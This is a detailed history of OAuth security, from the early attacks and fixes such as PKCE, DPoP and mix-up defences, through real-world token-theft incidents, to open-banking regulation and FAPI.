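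Hammer expected OAuth 2.0 to spread widely for lack of alternatives, which it did. He also expected major security failures within a couple of years. Early in 2013, the researcher Egor Homakov demonstrated an attack on users of Facebook, whose documentation Hammer had recommended as a good model for developers who were not security experts. The attack combined OAuth with a bug in the Chrome browser to obtain credentials for any application that a Facebook user had already approved.

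But he was wrong that the OAuth name was in decline. Bonfim, Santos and Braga report in *Mapping the Future of OAuth* that by November 2025 the IETF had published 33 RFCs on OAuth and the working group had 14 active drafts. Those figures also fit his complaint about a flood of extensions.

### The 2013 threat model and the first field studies

The IETF published its first collection of attacks and defences for OAuth 2.0, RFC 6819, in January 2013. *OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, 2011), a working group draft of it, had circulated eighteen months earlier. The RFC covers each part of the protocol separately, so a team building an authorisation server, for example, can find the threats that apply to its work. It met the milestone for consolidated security advice only three months after OAuth 2.0 became a formal standard.

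The advice in RFC 6819 did not settle matters, partly because of its assumptions. An early version in the IETF archive considers only clients built for a particular service by developers who know its API addresses in advance. Hammer objected more broadly that OAuth 2.0 left too many choices open for there to be a single protocol to analyse. RFC 6819 was also Informational, so it changed none of the requirements in RFC 6749.

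In 2012 San-Tsai Sun and Konstantin Beznosov examined the OAuth services of Facebook, Microsoft and Google, and 96 popular websites that accepted Facebook logins. They found flaws that let an attacker read a victim's profile or log in to a website as the victim. They traced the flaws to design decisions that favoured simplicity for developers over security.

In *OAuth Demystified for Mobile Application Developers* (2014), Eric Chen and colleagues looked at more than 600 popular phone applications. Of the 149 that used OAuth, 89 (60%) had implemented it incorrectly and were vulnerable. The researchers also read the specifications as a phone developer would, and found that important steps were unclear or missing.

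One common mistake was to treat an access token as proof of who the user is. Suppose a user gives a dishonest quiz app access to their profile. The quiz app's owner can send the resulting token to a shopping app's server. If that server uses the token to fetch the profile from the provider and checks nothing else, it will log the quiz app's owner in as the user. A token shows that somebody granted access to some client, and the server has to check which client. Hardt and colleagues still warn against using tokens this way without carefully studying the provider's documentation.

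Both studies focused on OAuth login, so their failure rates may not apply to programs that only fetch data. The studies still weaken Tschofenig's hope that most developers could leave the details to a library. A library can build a correct request, but the shopping app's mistake is in how its own server interprets the response.

### PKCE: proving who started the grant

Phone applications had another weakness that correct code could not remove. After the user approves a request, the authorisation server sends the browser back to the application, often through a private address such as "com.example.app:/callback". Many operating systems cannot stop a malicious application from claiming the same address, in which case it may receive the authorisation code. Since a phone application cannot keep a secret to prove its identity, the malicious one can then exchange the code for a token.

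RFC 7636, published in September 2015, answered this with PKCE, the technique that gives each request its own random secret. It works as follows.

1. **Create a verifier.** The client generates a random string of 43 to 128 characters. The example in the RFC is `dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk`.
2. **Calculate the challenge.** The client puts the verifier through SHA-256, a function that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, and writes the result as text: `E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM`.
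3. **Send the challenge.** The client includes the challenge in its authorisation request and keeps the verifier to itself. The authorisation server stores the challenge alongside the code it issues.
4. **Reveal the verifier.** When the client exchanges the code, it sends the verifier too. The server repeats the second step and issues a token only if the result equals the stored challenge.

The *challenge* is BASE64URL(SHA-256(*verifier*)), where BASE64URL encodes the hash as text. The malicious application may have both the code and the challenge, but it would need the verifier to get a token.

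OAuth 1.0 had a similar protection. Its temporary request token came with a secret that the provider sent directly to the client, and nobody could complete the exchange without the secret. OAuth 2.0 removed that step to simplify the protocol, and phone applications had no equivalent for nearly three years after RFC 6749.

PKCE later proved useful for websites too, because it also stops code injection. In this attack, an attacker steals a victim's code, starts a session at the printing service and inserts the stolen code there. The printing service exchanges the code using its own valid secret and attaches the victim's photos to the attacker's account. With PKCE the exchange fails, because the verifier from the attacker's session does not match the challenge tied to the victim's code.

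RFC 7636 also allowed a "plain" method, in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so anyone who sees the request learns the secret. At a working group meeting in March 2026, John Bradley asked the editors of OAuth 2.1 to remove the method, and several others agreed, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). The September draft omitted it, eleven years after RFC 7636. An attacker could also delete the challenge from a request on its way to the server, and a server that treated PKCE as optional would then issue an unprotected code. Lodderstedt (2023) listed this "PKCE downgrade attack" in a draft of the advice that became RFC 9700.

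### The 2016 formal analysis and mixed-up servers

Most early research looked for mistakes in particular products. In *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016), Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz examined whether OAuth 2.0 was secure when everybody followed the rules. They built a detailed mathematical model of the web, with browsers, servers, scripts and attackers, and covered all four grant types. They defined security as preventing attackers from reaching a user's data, logging in as the user, or making the user's session act on somebody else's account, and then tried to prove that OAuth met this definition.

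The proof failed at four points, and each failure revealed an attack:

- **Forwarded passwords.** If an authorisation server used a particular type of redirect, numbered 307, the browser could resend the user's login form, including the password, to the client.
- **Leaked state.** A client's web page could reveal the value that linked a browser to a request, which would let an attacker interfere with the user's session.
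- **Confused sessions.** A client that recorded the user's choice of provider only in the return address could end up connecting the user to the attacker's account.
- **Mix-up.** A client that worked with several authorisation servers could send one server's code to another.

The researchers proposed fixes and proved that the corrected protocol had all three properties, assuming developers also followed the existing security advice.

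The mix-up attack took the longest to repair. Suppose the printing service accepts photos from an honest site and a malicious one, and a user chooses the malicious site.

1. The printing service notes the user's choice and sends the browser to the malicious site's authorisation server.
2. That server immediately redirects the browser to the honest site, with a request in the printing service's name.
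3. The user may already have approved the printing service there, in which case the honest site returns a code without asking again.
4. The printing service still believes it is dealing with the malicious site, and sends the code there to exchange it.

The malicious site now has a code for the user's photos on the honest site. PKCE does not help, because the printing service sends the verifier with the code, and the malicious site can copy the original challenge into its own request in the second step.

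In the main repair, the authorisation server includes its name when it returns the code. The client compares this name with that of the server it sent the request to and stops if they differ. RFC 9207, by Karsten Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, standardised this in March 2022, six years after the analysis. A client can instead use a different return address for each server and check that the response arrives at the right one.

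The working group was still adjusting the defence in 2026. At the March meeting, Kaixuan Luo, a security researcher, objected that requiring a name in the response would not be enough on its own. The September draft of OAuth 2.1 requires servers to send the name but lets clients choose either defence.

### Return addresses, implicit grants and a second look at passwords

The server sends the code or token to a return address, so an attacker who controls that address can steal it. Under RFC 6749, many providers checked only part of the address, such as whether it began with the printing service's domain. But a website may contain an "open redirector", a page that forwards visitors to any address given in the link. An attacker could give that page as the return address and pass the provider's check, and the page would then forward the browser, along with the code, to the attacker's site. The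 repair is to compare the whole address, character by character, with the one the client registered. The OAuth 2.1 draft allows only the port number to differ, and only for a program running on the user's own computer.

The implicit grant was riskier because it put a working token in the browser's address bar. Scripts on the page, the browser's history or a badly chosen link could expose the token, and the client had no later step in which to prove its identity. The grant made sense when web pages could not easily call another company's server. Once browsers allowed that, a page could use the authorisation code grant with PKCE instead. RFC 6750 also let clients put tokens in the web address of an API call, where they could end up in server logs. OAuth 2.1 removes both options.

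It also drops the password grant and no longer assumes that a login page inside an application is safe. Some phone applications opened the provider's login page in their own window, where they could record every keystroke. To the user this looked like OAuth, but the application could read the password just as a Twitter client could in 2008. For this reason, RFC 8252, published in October 2017, requires phone applications to use the device's browser for login.

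### Tying tokens to a key

None of these repairs helps once a thief has an access token. The working group knew this before OAuth 2.0 was final. *OAuth 2.0 Security - Going Beyond Bearer Tokens*, a blog post from September 2012, describes a new draft on what might come after bearer tokens. The IETF did not publish a standard for tokens tied to a TLS certificate (RFC 8705) until February 2020. A method that ordinary applications could use more easily, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP, RFC 9449), followed in September 2023.

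With DPoP, the client creates a public key and a matching private key, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. For each API call, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the call's method and URL, the time and a hash of the token. The API checks the signature against the public key, so someone who has the token but not the private key cannot use it.

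DPoP brings back signed calls, eleven years after RFC 6749 dropped them, but in an easier form. An OAuth 1.0 client had to sign a sorted list of everything in the call, while a DPoP client signs a few fixed items. Each copy of an application can also create its own key, so developers do not need to hide one shared secret in every copy.

Hammer's charge about security therefore looks better founded than Tschofenig's reply suggested. PKCE and DPoP each restored a protection that OAuth 1.0 had and OAuth 2.0 removed. But going back to version 1.0 would not have solved the problem of secrets in phone applications, and version 1.0 had a session fixation flaw despite its signatures. The working group also never required servers to tie access tokens to a key. Hardt and colleagues say that servers "should" do so, which means that in 2026 a provider can follow the latest draft and still issue bearer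 tokens. The history of attacks after 2017 covers what thieves did with such tokens.

### RFC 9700 and OAuth 2.1

The IETF gathered these lessons into RFC 9700, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, in January 2025, more than twelve years after RFC 6749. Jones (2024) reviewed its twenty-sixth draft for the IETF's security reviewers in April 2024, and publication took another nine months.

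Unlike RFC 6819, RFC 9700 turned much of the security advice for OAuth into requirements. Clients that cannot keep a secret must use PKCE, servers must match redirect URIs exactly, and nobody may use the password grant. It advises against the implicit grant but does not ban it. Each provider still sets its own shut-off date for the older methods.

With OAuth 2.1, new developers should no longer have to read RFC 6749 and then a series of later documents to learn which parts of it to ignore. The September 2026 draft has 103 pages, whereas Hammer hoped in 2012 for "a 2.1 that's really 1.5", about ten pages long and written outside the IETF.

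Its schedule has slipped. Slides for the March 2025 IETF meeting listed a final working group review planned before that July. In September 2026, three months before the planned submission to the steering group, the draft still contained a note to add the rules for browser-based clients once a separate document was finished. That document was "waiting for cookies" in November 2025, according to the IETF (2025) minutes, apparently a reference to the unfinished revision of the browser cookie standard.

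### New attacks since RFC 9700

Researchers presented a new attack to the working group in January 2025, the same month RFC 9700 came out. By July 2026, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) described four such attacks. The draft would extend RFC 9700 without replacing it.

The first, audience injection, affects clients that prove their identity with a signed statement, as the OAuth 2.1 draft recommends, instead of a shared secret. The statement names the server it is meant for. A malicious authorisation server can claim an honest server's address, so the client signs a statement addressed to the honest server and sends it to the attacker. The attacker can then pose as the client from the start, so DPoP cannot stop the attack. The recommended fix is for the client to address the statement to the server's verified name.

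Another attack exploits brokers, companies that handle OAuth connections for many applications. If a broker registers with a photo site only once, the site cannot tell those applications apart. A user who has approved one of them may then give a malicious one access through the same broker without seeing another consent page.

The third attack extends the 2016 mix-up to services that connect to many outside tools, some of which strangers can add. A malicious tool starts the grant, redirects the browser to an honest tool's provider and receives the resulting code. The name check from RFC 9207 can fail here if the service stores each tool's server addresses without linking them to the name. Würtele and colleagues instead require the service to give every connection its own identifier and check it when the browser returns.

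Luo, a co-author, told the working group in October 2025 that researchers had found more than 20 major vendors vulnerable to this attack, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Samsung. Microsoft redesigned its connector system while fixing a flaw rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity. Luo's message did not include the number of vendors tested, so the count cannot show how common the mistake is.

The fourth attack, which worked against more than 35 vendors, closely resembles the session fixation flaw of 2009, in which a victim approves a grant that the attacker started. It can happen when a phone application opens a browser that has no record of who is logged in to the application, so the developer puts a session identifier in the link. PKCE does not detect the change of user, because the victim's browser completes the whole grant and the codes match. The client has to check that the person who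 finishes the grant is the one who started it, as OAuth 1.0 clients had to do after Revision A.

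## Attacks that used granted access, 2017 to 2026

The repairs to OAuth 2.0 make it harder for an outsider to steal or redirect a grant. They do little if a user approves a dishonest client, if an approved client passes the data on, or if an intruder breaks into the client and takes its tokens. All three happened on a large scale between 2017 and 2026. Platforms responded with controls that OAuth leaves to them, such as reviewing apps, and these placed new burdens on developers and customers.

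### The Google Docs worm

On 3 May 2017 many Gmail users received an email that seemed to come from someone they knew, inviting them to open a Google Doc. The link led to a Google consent page, where an attacker's app named "Google Docs" asked for access to their account. When a user approved the request, the app sent the same invitation to people in the user's contact list.

Google (2017) stopped the worm within an hour by cancelling the app's access and removing the fake pages. Google said the worm had reached fewer than 0.1% of users, which Threatpost calculated could mean up to a million people. Google found that the app had accessed only contact information.

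As eWeek pointed out, the attack used OAuth's ordinary functions, and nobody had to give the attacker a password. The trick worked because Google had let a stranger register an app under the name of one of Google's own products.

Eight days later, on 11 May, Google (2017) told developers that under new rules it would assess the risk of web apps and hold some for manual review, which it hoped to finish in three to seven business days. Until then, users would see an error message instead of the consent page. In July, Google (2017) replaced the error with a warning that it had not verified the app. This made testing easier for developers, but users could click past the warning.

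Google later limited how many new users an app could gain in a day and how quickly it could gain them, according to eWeek's *Google Rolls Out New Measure To Protect Against OAuth Abuse*. These limits are well suited to slowing this kind of attack, because a worm has to gain users quickly to spread, but they also hold back legitimate apps that suddenly become popular.

### Facebook's friend permissions and Cambridge Analytica

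From April 2010, a Facebook user who installed an app could give it information about their friends as well as themselves. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) lists dozens of types of data, including friends' birthdays, photos, relationships, and religious and political views. Facebook did not ask the friends, who could opt out only through a separate page of app settings that people who used no apps had little reason to visit. Developers generally got access by ticking a box to accept Facebook's policies.

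OAuth has one resource owner approve each grant. This works for a user's own private photos, but a friend's birthday also concerns the friend, and the protocol has no step for getting the friend's consent.

Facebook closed these permissions to new apps on 30 April 2014. Spehar (2014), in *The New Facebook Login and Graph API 2.0*, also announced that Facebook would review any request for more than a user's public profile, email address and friend list. Existing apps had a year to comply.

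The data harvest for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, took place during that year. The dates come from the *Complaint* (2019) that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed when it sued Facebook for misleading investors about the harvest. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic researcher, could keep using the old permissions because he had created his app in November 2013. In June 2014 he agreed to collect data for the consultancy. A survey company then recruited and paid about 270,000 people to install the app and take a personality test.

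By the end of May 2015 Kogan had handed over names, birthdays, locations, personality scores and page likes for about 30 million people in the United States, or roughly 110 for each person who took the test. Schroepfer (2018), in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, gave Facebook's higher estimate that Kogan might have shared data on up to 87 million people worldwide.

Facebook had authorised the app to collect this data. Kogan broke Facebook's policy against selling or transferring it, but he didn't break any rule of OAuth. Once he had copied the data, Facebook could not get it back by cancelling a token. In December 2015, after a report in *The Guardian*, Facebook told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete everything, and had to take their word that they had done so. Six months later, Kogan disclosed that he had transferred more than either had first admitted.

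Facebook acknowledged the matter publicly on 16 March 2018, 27 months after it learned of the transfer. Later that month, Facebook announced in *Cracking Down on Platform Abuse* (2018) that apps would need its approval to request anything beyond a user's name, profile photo and email address. Further restrictions followed on 4 April. The timing suggests that publicity did more than the misuse to change the rules.

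The Department of Justice alleged that Facebook had private arrangements that let dozens of developers keep access to friends' data after the published April 2015 deadline, some until June 2018.

### Tokens stolen from Drift

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of customers and sales, so Drift's owner, Salesloft, held tokens for their Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an intruder used these tokens to export large amounts of data from 8 to 18 August 2025. The intruder then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services.

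The break-in had started months earlier. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing source code, from March to June. According to The Record, the intruder later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens from there.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that the theft affected them. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and the count of 22 leaves out any affected company that did not disclose it.

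Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce itself. The intruder used Drift's genuine bearer tokens and sent some calls through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, so Salesforce was evidently accepting those tokens from machines unrelated to Drift.

On 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. These emergency measures did not change the rules for other apps. Salesloft asked customers that day to reconnect Drift, but Krebs on Security (2025) noted that the company did not tell them about the token theft. Google disclosed the theft on 26 August.

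Two days later Google said the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email product and used them to read mail in a very small number of business accounts. Salesforce's connection with Salesloft was working again on 7 September, according to SecurityWeek.

### Klue and other thefts from integrations

SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the Drift theft and later thefts from two other companies, Gainsight and Klue, to the ShinyHunters crime group. The attribution is uncertain because a group calling itself Icarus claimed the Klue theft. ShinyHunters had previously tricked Salesforce users into approving a malicious version of Data Loader, a tool for moving records in and out of Salesforce. The Google Docs worm had used much the same deception about eight years earlier.

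The Klue case, from June 2026, is the best documented of the later thefts. Klue gathers information about its customers' competitors, and its Battlecards product connects to the customers' sales systems. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, reports that the intruder apparently got in with a credential that Klue had created for a trial integration and left active after abandoning the integration. The intruder took customers' tokens for Salesforce. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, reports in its *Cybersecurity Alert* that the intruder also took tokens for services including Slack, Google Drive and Zoom.

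Klue detected the intrusion on 12 June, and Salesforce disabled the Battlecards connection on 17 June. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) names seven affected companies, five of which sell cybersecurity products or services: Huntress, ReliaQuest, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium. ReliaQuest had noticed the suspicious activity first and alerted Klue. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales notes, but found no sign that the intruder had reached passwords or payment details.

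### What each control could have prevented

Platforms mainly use five controls against this kind of misuse. None of them would have dealt with every case.

| Control | Google Docs worm | Cambridge Analytica | Drift and Klue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of apps | A reviewer could have rejected the false name | A reviewer could have asked why a personality test needed friends' data | Little help, because both were genuine products |
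| Restricted scopes, which an app can request only after extra checks | Effective if they covered contacts and sending email | Effective if they covered friends' data | Could have reduced what each token exposed |
| Administrator approval | Could have protected work accounts but not personal ones | No help, because these were personal accounts | Little help, because customers wanted the connection |
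| Shorter token life | No help, because the worm lasted about an hour | Little help, because the app could collect data straight away | Some help, if the client also had to renew its grant |
| Removal of unused grants | No help | No help | Only for customers who had stopped using the product |

### App review and the Gmail audits

*What to Expect on April 30* (Cross, 2015) reports that Facebook reviewed more than 40,000 apps in the first year of its programme. Apps that used the new login requested half as many permissions on average, and the share of people who completed it rose by 11 percentage points. These are Facebook's own figures and do not show how many developers gave up, but they suggest that many apps had been asking for data they could do without. Similarly, Google's *Update on Project Strobe* reports that the number of Android apps with access to text messages and call logs fell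 by more than 98% after the company restricted those permissions.

Gmail apps faced the most expensive review. In October 2018, three months after a newspaper reported how much email outside developers could see, Google restricted the scopes for reading and managing messages. Under the terms in *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem* (Wen, 2018), an app had to request the narrowest scope that would work and could not sell the data or use it to target advertisements. Most apps also had to pass an outside security assessment, which would cost the developer from $15,000 to $75,000 or more, whether or not the app passed.

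Google gave developers much less time than Facebook had. Developers had to apply for review by 15 February 2019. If they missed that deadline, Google would revoke their existing grants after 31 March, less than six months after the announcement.

Small companies were the worst hit. *Google's stunning plan to avoid apps slurping Gmail inboxes* (The Register, 2019) reports that James Ivings, co-founder of a company whose app unsubscribes people from newsletters, said the company would probably have to close. Google had approved only two auditors, which Ivings said gave them a monopoly. He would have preferred narrower scopes, like GitHub's, or penalties for companies that broke the rules. Kyryl Bystriakov, who founded another email app, supported stricter privacy rules but thought a company that sold subscriptions posed less risk than one that sold data.

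The assessment can now cost far less. Google's *Security Assessment* still requires one every year, but at one of two levels, depending on the number of users, the scopes and other signs of risk. The makers of inbox.dog, an app that uses Gmail, say they paid about $550.

The requirement still deters some developers. In *What happened to Local App Gmail API access?*, loknload (2026) described being refused Gmail access for an iPhone app because it had not been assessed. The developer had read that an assessment typically cost more than $10,000 and called that "just not feasible". In 2018, Google exempted apps that stored data only on the user's device from the full assessment. According to Google, apps for personal use with fewer than 100 users are still exempt from verification, so a hobbyist can build a Gmail tool but has to go through review before expanding it beyond those limits.

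### Administrator approval

Platforms can also leave the decision to an organisation's administrator. In 2017, Google gave its business customers a way to choose which apps could reach their data. In 2018, Facebook began requiring a group administrator's consent, as well as its own approval, before an app could use a group's content. Making these decisions takes up the customer's staff time. Employees may have to wait for a tool or do without it, and a little-known developer has to convince each customer separately.

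Administrator approval can also replace the platform's review. Google's 2018 restrictions on Gmail did not apply to business accounts, and an administrator can still approve an app that Google has not verified. This makes sense when the administrator knows the supplier and has time to check it. But the five cybersecurity companies in the Klue case had more expertise than most customers, and even they might not have found one forgotten credential inside Klue's systems by checking before they connected it.

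### Expiry, unused grants and detection

Shortening the life of access tokens makes relatively little extra work for developers, because software can fetch new tokens automatically. An intruder who also steals refresh tokens, as the one at Drift did, can fetch new tokens too, so shorter lives give only limited protection against such an attack.

Making the user approve the app again sets a firmer limit. Google's 2018 rules required this at regular intervals for apps that read a user's email but that the user didn't regularly open. However, users have to deal with another request, and useful background services lose access if a user ignores it.

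Facebook similarly began in 2018 to withdraw an app's access to a person's data if that person seemed not to have used the app for three months. Use is hard to recognise. Facebook (2018) admitted that it had started with a very conservative definition of use and was looking for more signs of activity. A tax app that people open once a year could lose access between visits.

A platform can remove only the unused grants it can see. Salesforce could see which companies had connected Klue, but the forgotten credential was inside Klue's own systems, where only Klue could have found and disabled it.

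Detection tools look for suspicious behaviour by apps that already have access. In July 2026 SC Media reported that Microsoft had added risk scores for connected apps and faster detection of unusual API activity to its Defender for Cloud Apps product. Customers need the product and staff to act on its alerts, so many small organisations cannot use this protection.

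## Bank account access: security required by regulators

Google and Facebook wrote the rules for apps on their own platforms and could change them within months. Banks had much less control over budgeting and payment apps, many of which logged in with customers' passwords, as Twitter apps once did. European and British regulators ordered banks to provide a safer way to connect. In the United States, the industry started building one voluntarily, and the government's attempt to require it stalled in court.

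### How screen scraping works

A budgeting app that shows all of a user's accounts needs balances and transactions from several banks. It can get them by screen scraping, in which the user types their username and password for each bank into the app. The app usually passes these to a data aggregator, a company that connects many apps to many banks. The aggregator's software logs in to the bank's website as the user and copies the figures from pages designed for human readers. The aggregator keeps the password so that it can log in again the next day.

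Sharing a bank login has all the faults of sharing a Twitter password, with more at stake because the login may also allow payments. Scraping is also unreliable. If the bank moves the balance to another part of the page, the software may find nothing or copy the wrong number. The OpenID Foundation's *What is the FAPI WG?* cites both insecurity and brittleness as reasons to replace scraping with structured APIs and OAuth tokens.

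### Why banks and aggregators disagreed

When an aggregator logs in with a customer's password, the bank cannot easily tell it from a thief and cannot limit what it reads. Banks therefore wanted to end this practice, known as scraping. Akoya, a data network that Wells Fargo and PNC use, asked the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to ban it outright in October 2025. According to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026), Akoya argued that without a ban, banks would have to pay for expensive APIs while their customers remained exposed to the risks of scraping.

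Aggregators valued scraping because it worked with any bank that had a website, whether or not the bank cooperated. It also gave them everything the customer could see, whereas an API provides only what the bank includes. Small banks may find APIs relatively expensive to build, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025), so a ban on scraping could leave their customers with no connection. If a bank controls the only route into an account, it can also slow access, charge for it or cut it off.

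Both sides also had money at stake. Banks earn fees when customers pay by card, and lose them when an app takes the payment straight from the account. This gave banks a commercial reason to restrict aggregators, but storing millions of bank passwords was also a real danger.

### The European directive and its technical rules

The European Union adopted its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) in November 2015. It required banks to let licensed companies read a customer's payment accounts, or start payments from them, if the customer agreed. Banks could not require a contract with the company first. Member states had until 13 January 2018 to put the directive into national law.

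The security details came in a separate regulation, most of which applied from 14 September 2019. It required strong customer authentication, meaning that customers had to prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. A stored password was therefore no longer enough to access an account.

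The regulation also required outside companies to identify themselves to the bank, so an aggregator could no longer pose as the customer. Each bank could build a dedicated interface, in practice an API, or let these companies use its ordinary online banking pages once they had presented a digital certificate.

The most disputed question was what should happen when a bank's API failed. Financial technology companies (fintechs) feared that banks would offer bad APIs and block every other way to access accounts. In May 2017 the European Commission proposed a fallback that would let companies use the customer's online banking pages if the API broke down, as long as they identified themselves. The European Banking Authority, which had drafted the rules, objected that banks would have to maintain two means of access.

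Under the final compromise, a bank could avoid building the fallback if its national regulator was satisfied with its API. The API had to have been widely used for at least three months, and the bank had to fix problems promptly. This gave banks a financial reason to build an API that worked.

Banks had to open test versions of their interfaces by 14 March 2019, six months before the main deadline. Even so, the British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, gave companies until 14 March 2020 to switch, because an abrupt cut-off would have disconnected apps that people were using. The deadline for strong authentication of online card purchases slipped further, to the end of 2020 in the EU and to March 2022 in the UK.

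PSD2 did not prescribe one API, so groups of banks wrote their own specifications. Banks in many countries adopted the Berlin Group's specification, and there was also a French one called STET. A company that wanted to operate across Europe had to write separate code for several versions or pay an aggregator to handle them. Small developers had faced much the same problem with the private token schemes that came before OAuth.

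### The order to Britain's nine largest banks

The UK avoided much of this variation by ordering a common standard. In August 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that the large, established banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. In February 2017 it ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to fund a new body that would write shared API specifications, and to implement them by 13 January 2018. The CMA wanted to help customers compare and switch accounts, and treated better security as a condition of doing so.

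Five of the nine banks needed more time. The first versions also sent customers through a series of web pages to approve an app, even if they had their bank's app on the same phone. Later guidelines told banks to let the budgeting app open the banking app directly, so that a customer could approve the request with a fingerprint. In January 2023, five years after the deadline, the CMA said six of the nine had met all its requirements.

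### What FAPI makes mandatory

OAuth 2.0 left so much optional that a bank could follow it correctly and still make weak security choices. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit standards body, closed off many of these choices with FAPI, originally short for Financial-grade API. FAPI is a profile, a set of rules that fixes the options in an existing specification. *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (Fett, Tonge and Heenan, 2025) describes it as suitable for high-security applications in general, so it is not limited to banks.

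| Choice | OAuth 2.0 (2012) | FAPI 1.0 Advanced (2021) | FAPI 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the client proves its identity | Often a shared secret | A certificate or a signed statement | A certificate or a signed statement |
| How the request reaches the authorisation server | Unsigned, through the user's browser | Signed by the client | Directly from the client, before the browser is involved |
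| Who can use a stolen access token | Whoever holds it | Only someone with the client's private key | Only someone with the client's private key |
| PKCE | Did not yet exist | Required only if the client sends its request directly | Always required |
| Defence against mix-up attacks | None | A signed response that names the server | The server's name in the response |

Under FAPI 2.0, when a budgeting app wants to read a customer's transactions, its server first sends the full request directly to the bank and proves its identity. The bank returns a short reference, and the customer's browser carries only that reference to the approval page. Neither the customer nor malicious software in the browser can alter the request, for instance by changing the return address. After approval, the bank issues a token tied to the app's private key, using either a TLS certificate or DPoP, in which the app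 signs a short statement for each call.

FAPI would have made Drift's stolen tokens harder to exploit, since they would not have worked without the private keys. An intruder who could also copy or use those keys could still have made valid calls. FAPI also does not stop a licensed app from misusing data the customer agreed to share.

Daniel Fett, the first-named editor of FAPI 2.0, worked on the 2016 formal analysis of OAuth 2.0. The working group now uses formal analysis before publication. FAPI 2.0 has its own attacker model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do, and the University of Stuttgart formally analysed the profile, according to the OpenID Foundation's *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile and FAPI 2.0 Message Signing*.

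### Drafts in production

The FAPI Working Group produced its main drafts of version 1.0 in 2017 and 2018. Sakimura, Bradley and Jay's *Financial-grade API Security Profile 1.0*, the final text, is dated 12 March 2021, more than three years after the deadline for Britain's nine banks. Version 2.0 became final in February 2025.

The British banks could not wait for FAPI to be finished, so they began with their own security profile. In August 2018 the technical authority of the body they funded agreed to switch to FAPI, which was still a draft. It did not vote to adopt the final version of FAPI 1.0 until 29 November 2023, according to Open Banking Limited's *Security Conformance Tool*. The OpenID Foundation stopped supporting the draft at the end of 2024. The Foundation's *OpenID Financial-grade API (FAPI) Conformance Tests Released for Final FAPI 1.0* (2021) acknowledged that many other organisations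 and jurisdictions had also started from the draft. The Foundation had to publish a list of differences between the draft and the final version to help them switch.

A final version gives implementers more certainty. It protects them on intellectual property, and the Foundation will not revise it further (Postnikov, 2025, *Implementer's Guide*). Guidance on new attacks must therefore go in a new document, so a bank that follows a final version still has to watch for later advice.

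### How conformance testing works

RFC 6749 had no official test, so a provider could call its service OAuth 2.0 without showing that it followed the specification. The OpenID Foundation runs a shared test suite for FAPI, with separate tests for authorisation servers and clients.

To test a bank's authorisation server, the suite acts as a budgeting app. It first completes a correct grant and uses the token. It then makes deliberate errors, such as sending an unregistered return address, an expired request or a token without the matching certificate. The bank passes only if it refuses each one. To test a budgeting app, the suite acts as the bank and sends faulty responses, such as one with a bad signature, which the app should reject.

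To have a deployment certified by the OpenID Foundation, an organisation runs the tests itself, then submits the logs and a signed declaration that its results are accurate. The Foundation publishes successful results, and its *Certified FAPI1 Adv. OpenID Providers & Profiles* lists the certified deployments. The tests have special versions for the extra requirements in the UK, Australia and Brazil.

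Refusal tests catch a mistake that earlier studies found in many OAuth applications, where a missing check goes unnoticed because everything works for an honest user. But a certificate covers only one configuration at one time. The suite does not test how a company protects its keys, and it would not have found the forgotten credential inside Klue's systems. A pass also does not mean that the bank's API is fast or has complete data.

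### Industry agreements in the United States

American banks and aggregators began moving to APIs through private contracts, before any rule required them to. The Financial Data Exchange, an industry group, publishes a common standard that reduces the cost of building API connections. Banks including JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo and Citi have signed agreements with aggregators. In March 2026 Truist, another large bank, agreed to move its customers to token-based connections with the aggregator Plaid.

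These agreements bind only the companies that sign them. Wells Fargo sent Trustly, an aggregator, two letters in October 2025 demanding that it stop scraping and stop using the bank's logos. PNC also told Trustly to stop scraping. American Banker reported that by April 2026 Trustly had removed Wells Fargo's logos but was still scraping data from the bank's customers.

Private contracts also let banks charge fees. JPMorganChase proposed to charge aggregators, with the highest prices for payment companies. This was partly because many API calls relied on the customer's initial permission rather than a new request. In September 2025 the bank and Plaid announced an agreement with an undisclosed "pricing structure". Banks said such fees covered the cost of secure connections, while fintech groups said the fees were illegal and would reduce competition.

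### Section 1033

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial accounts, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB began work on those rules in 2016. It published a proposal, *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights*, in October 2023 and finished the rule in October 2024.

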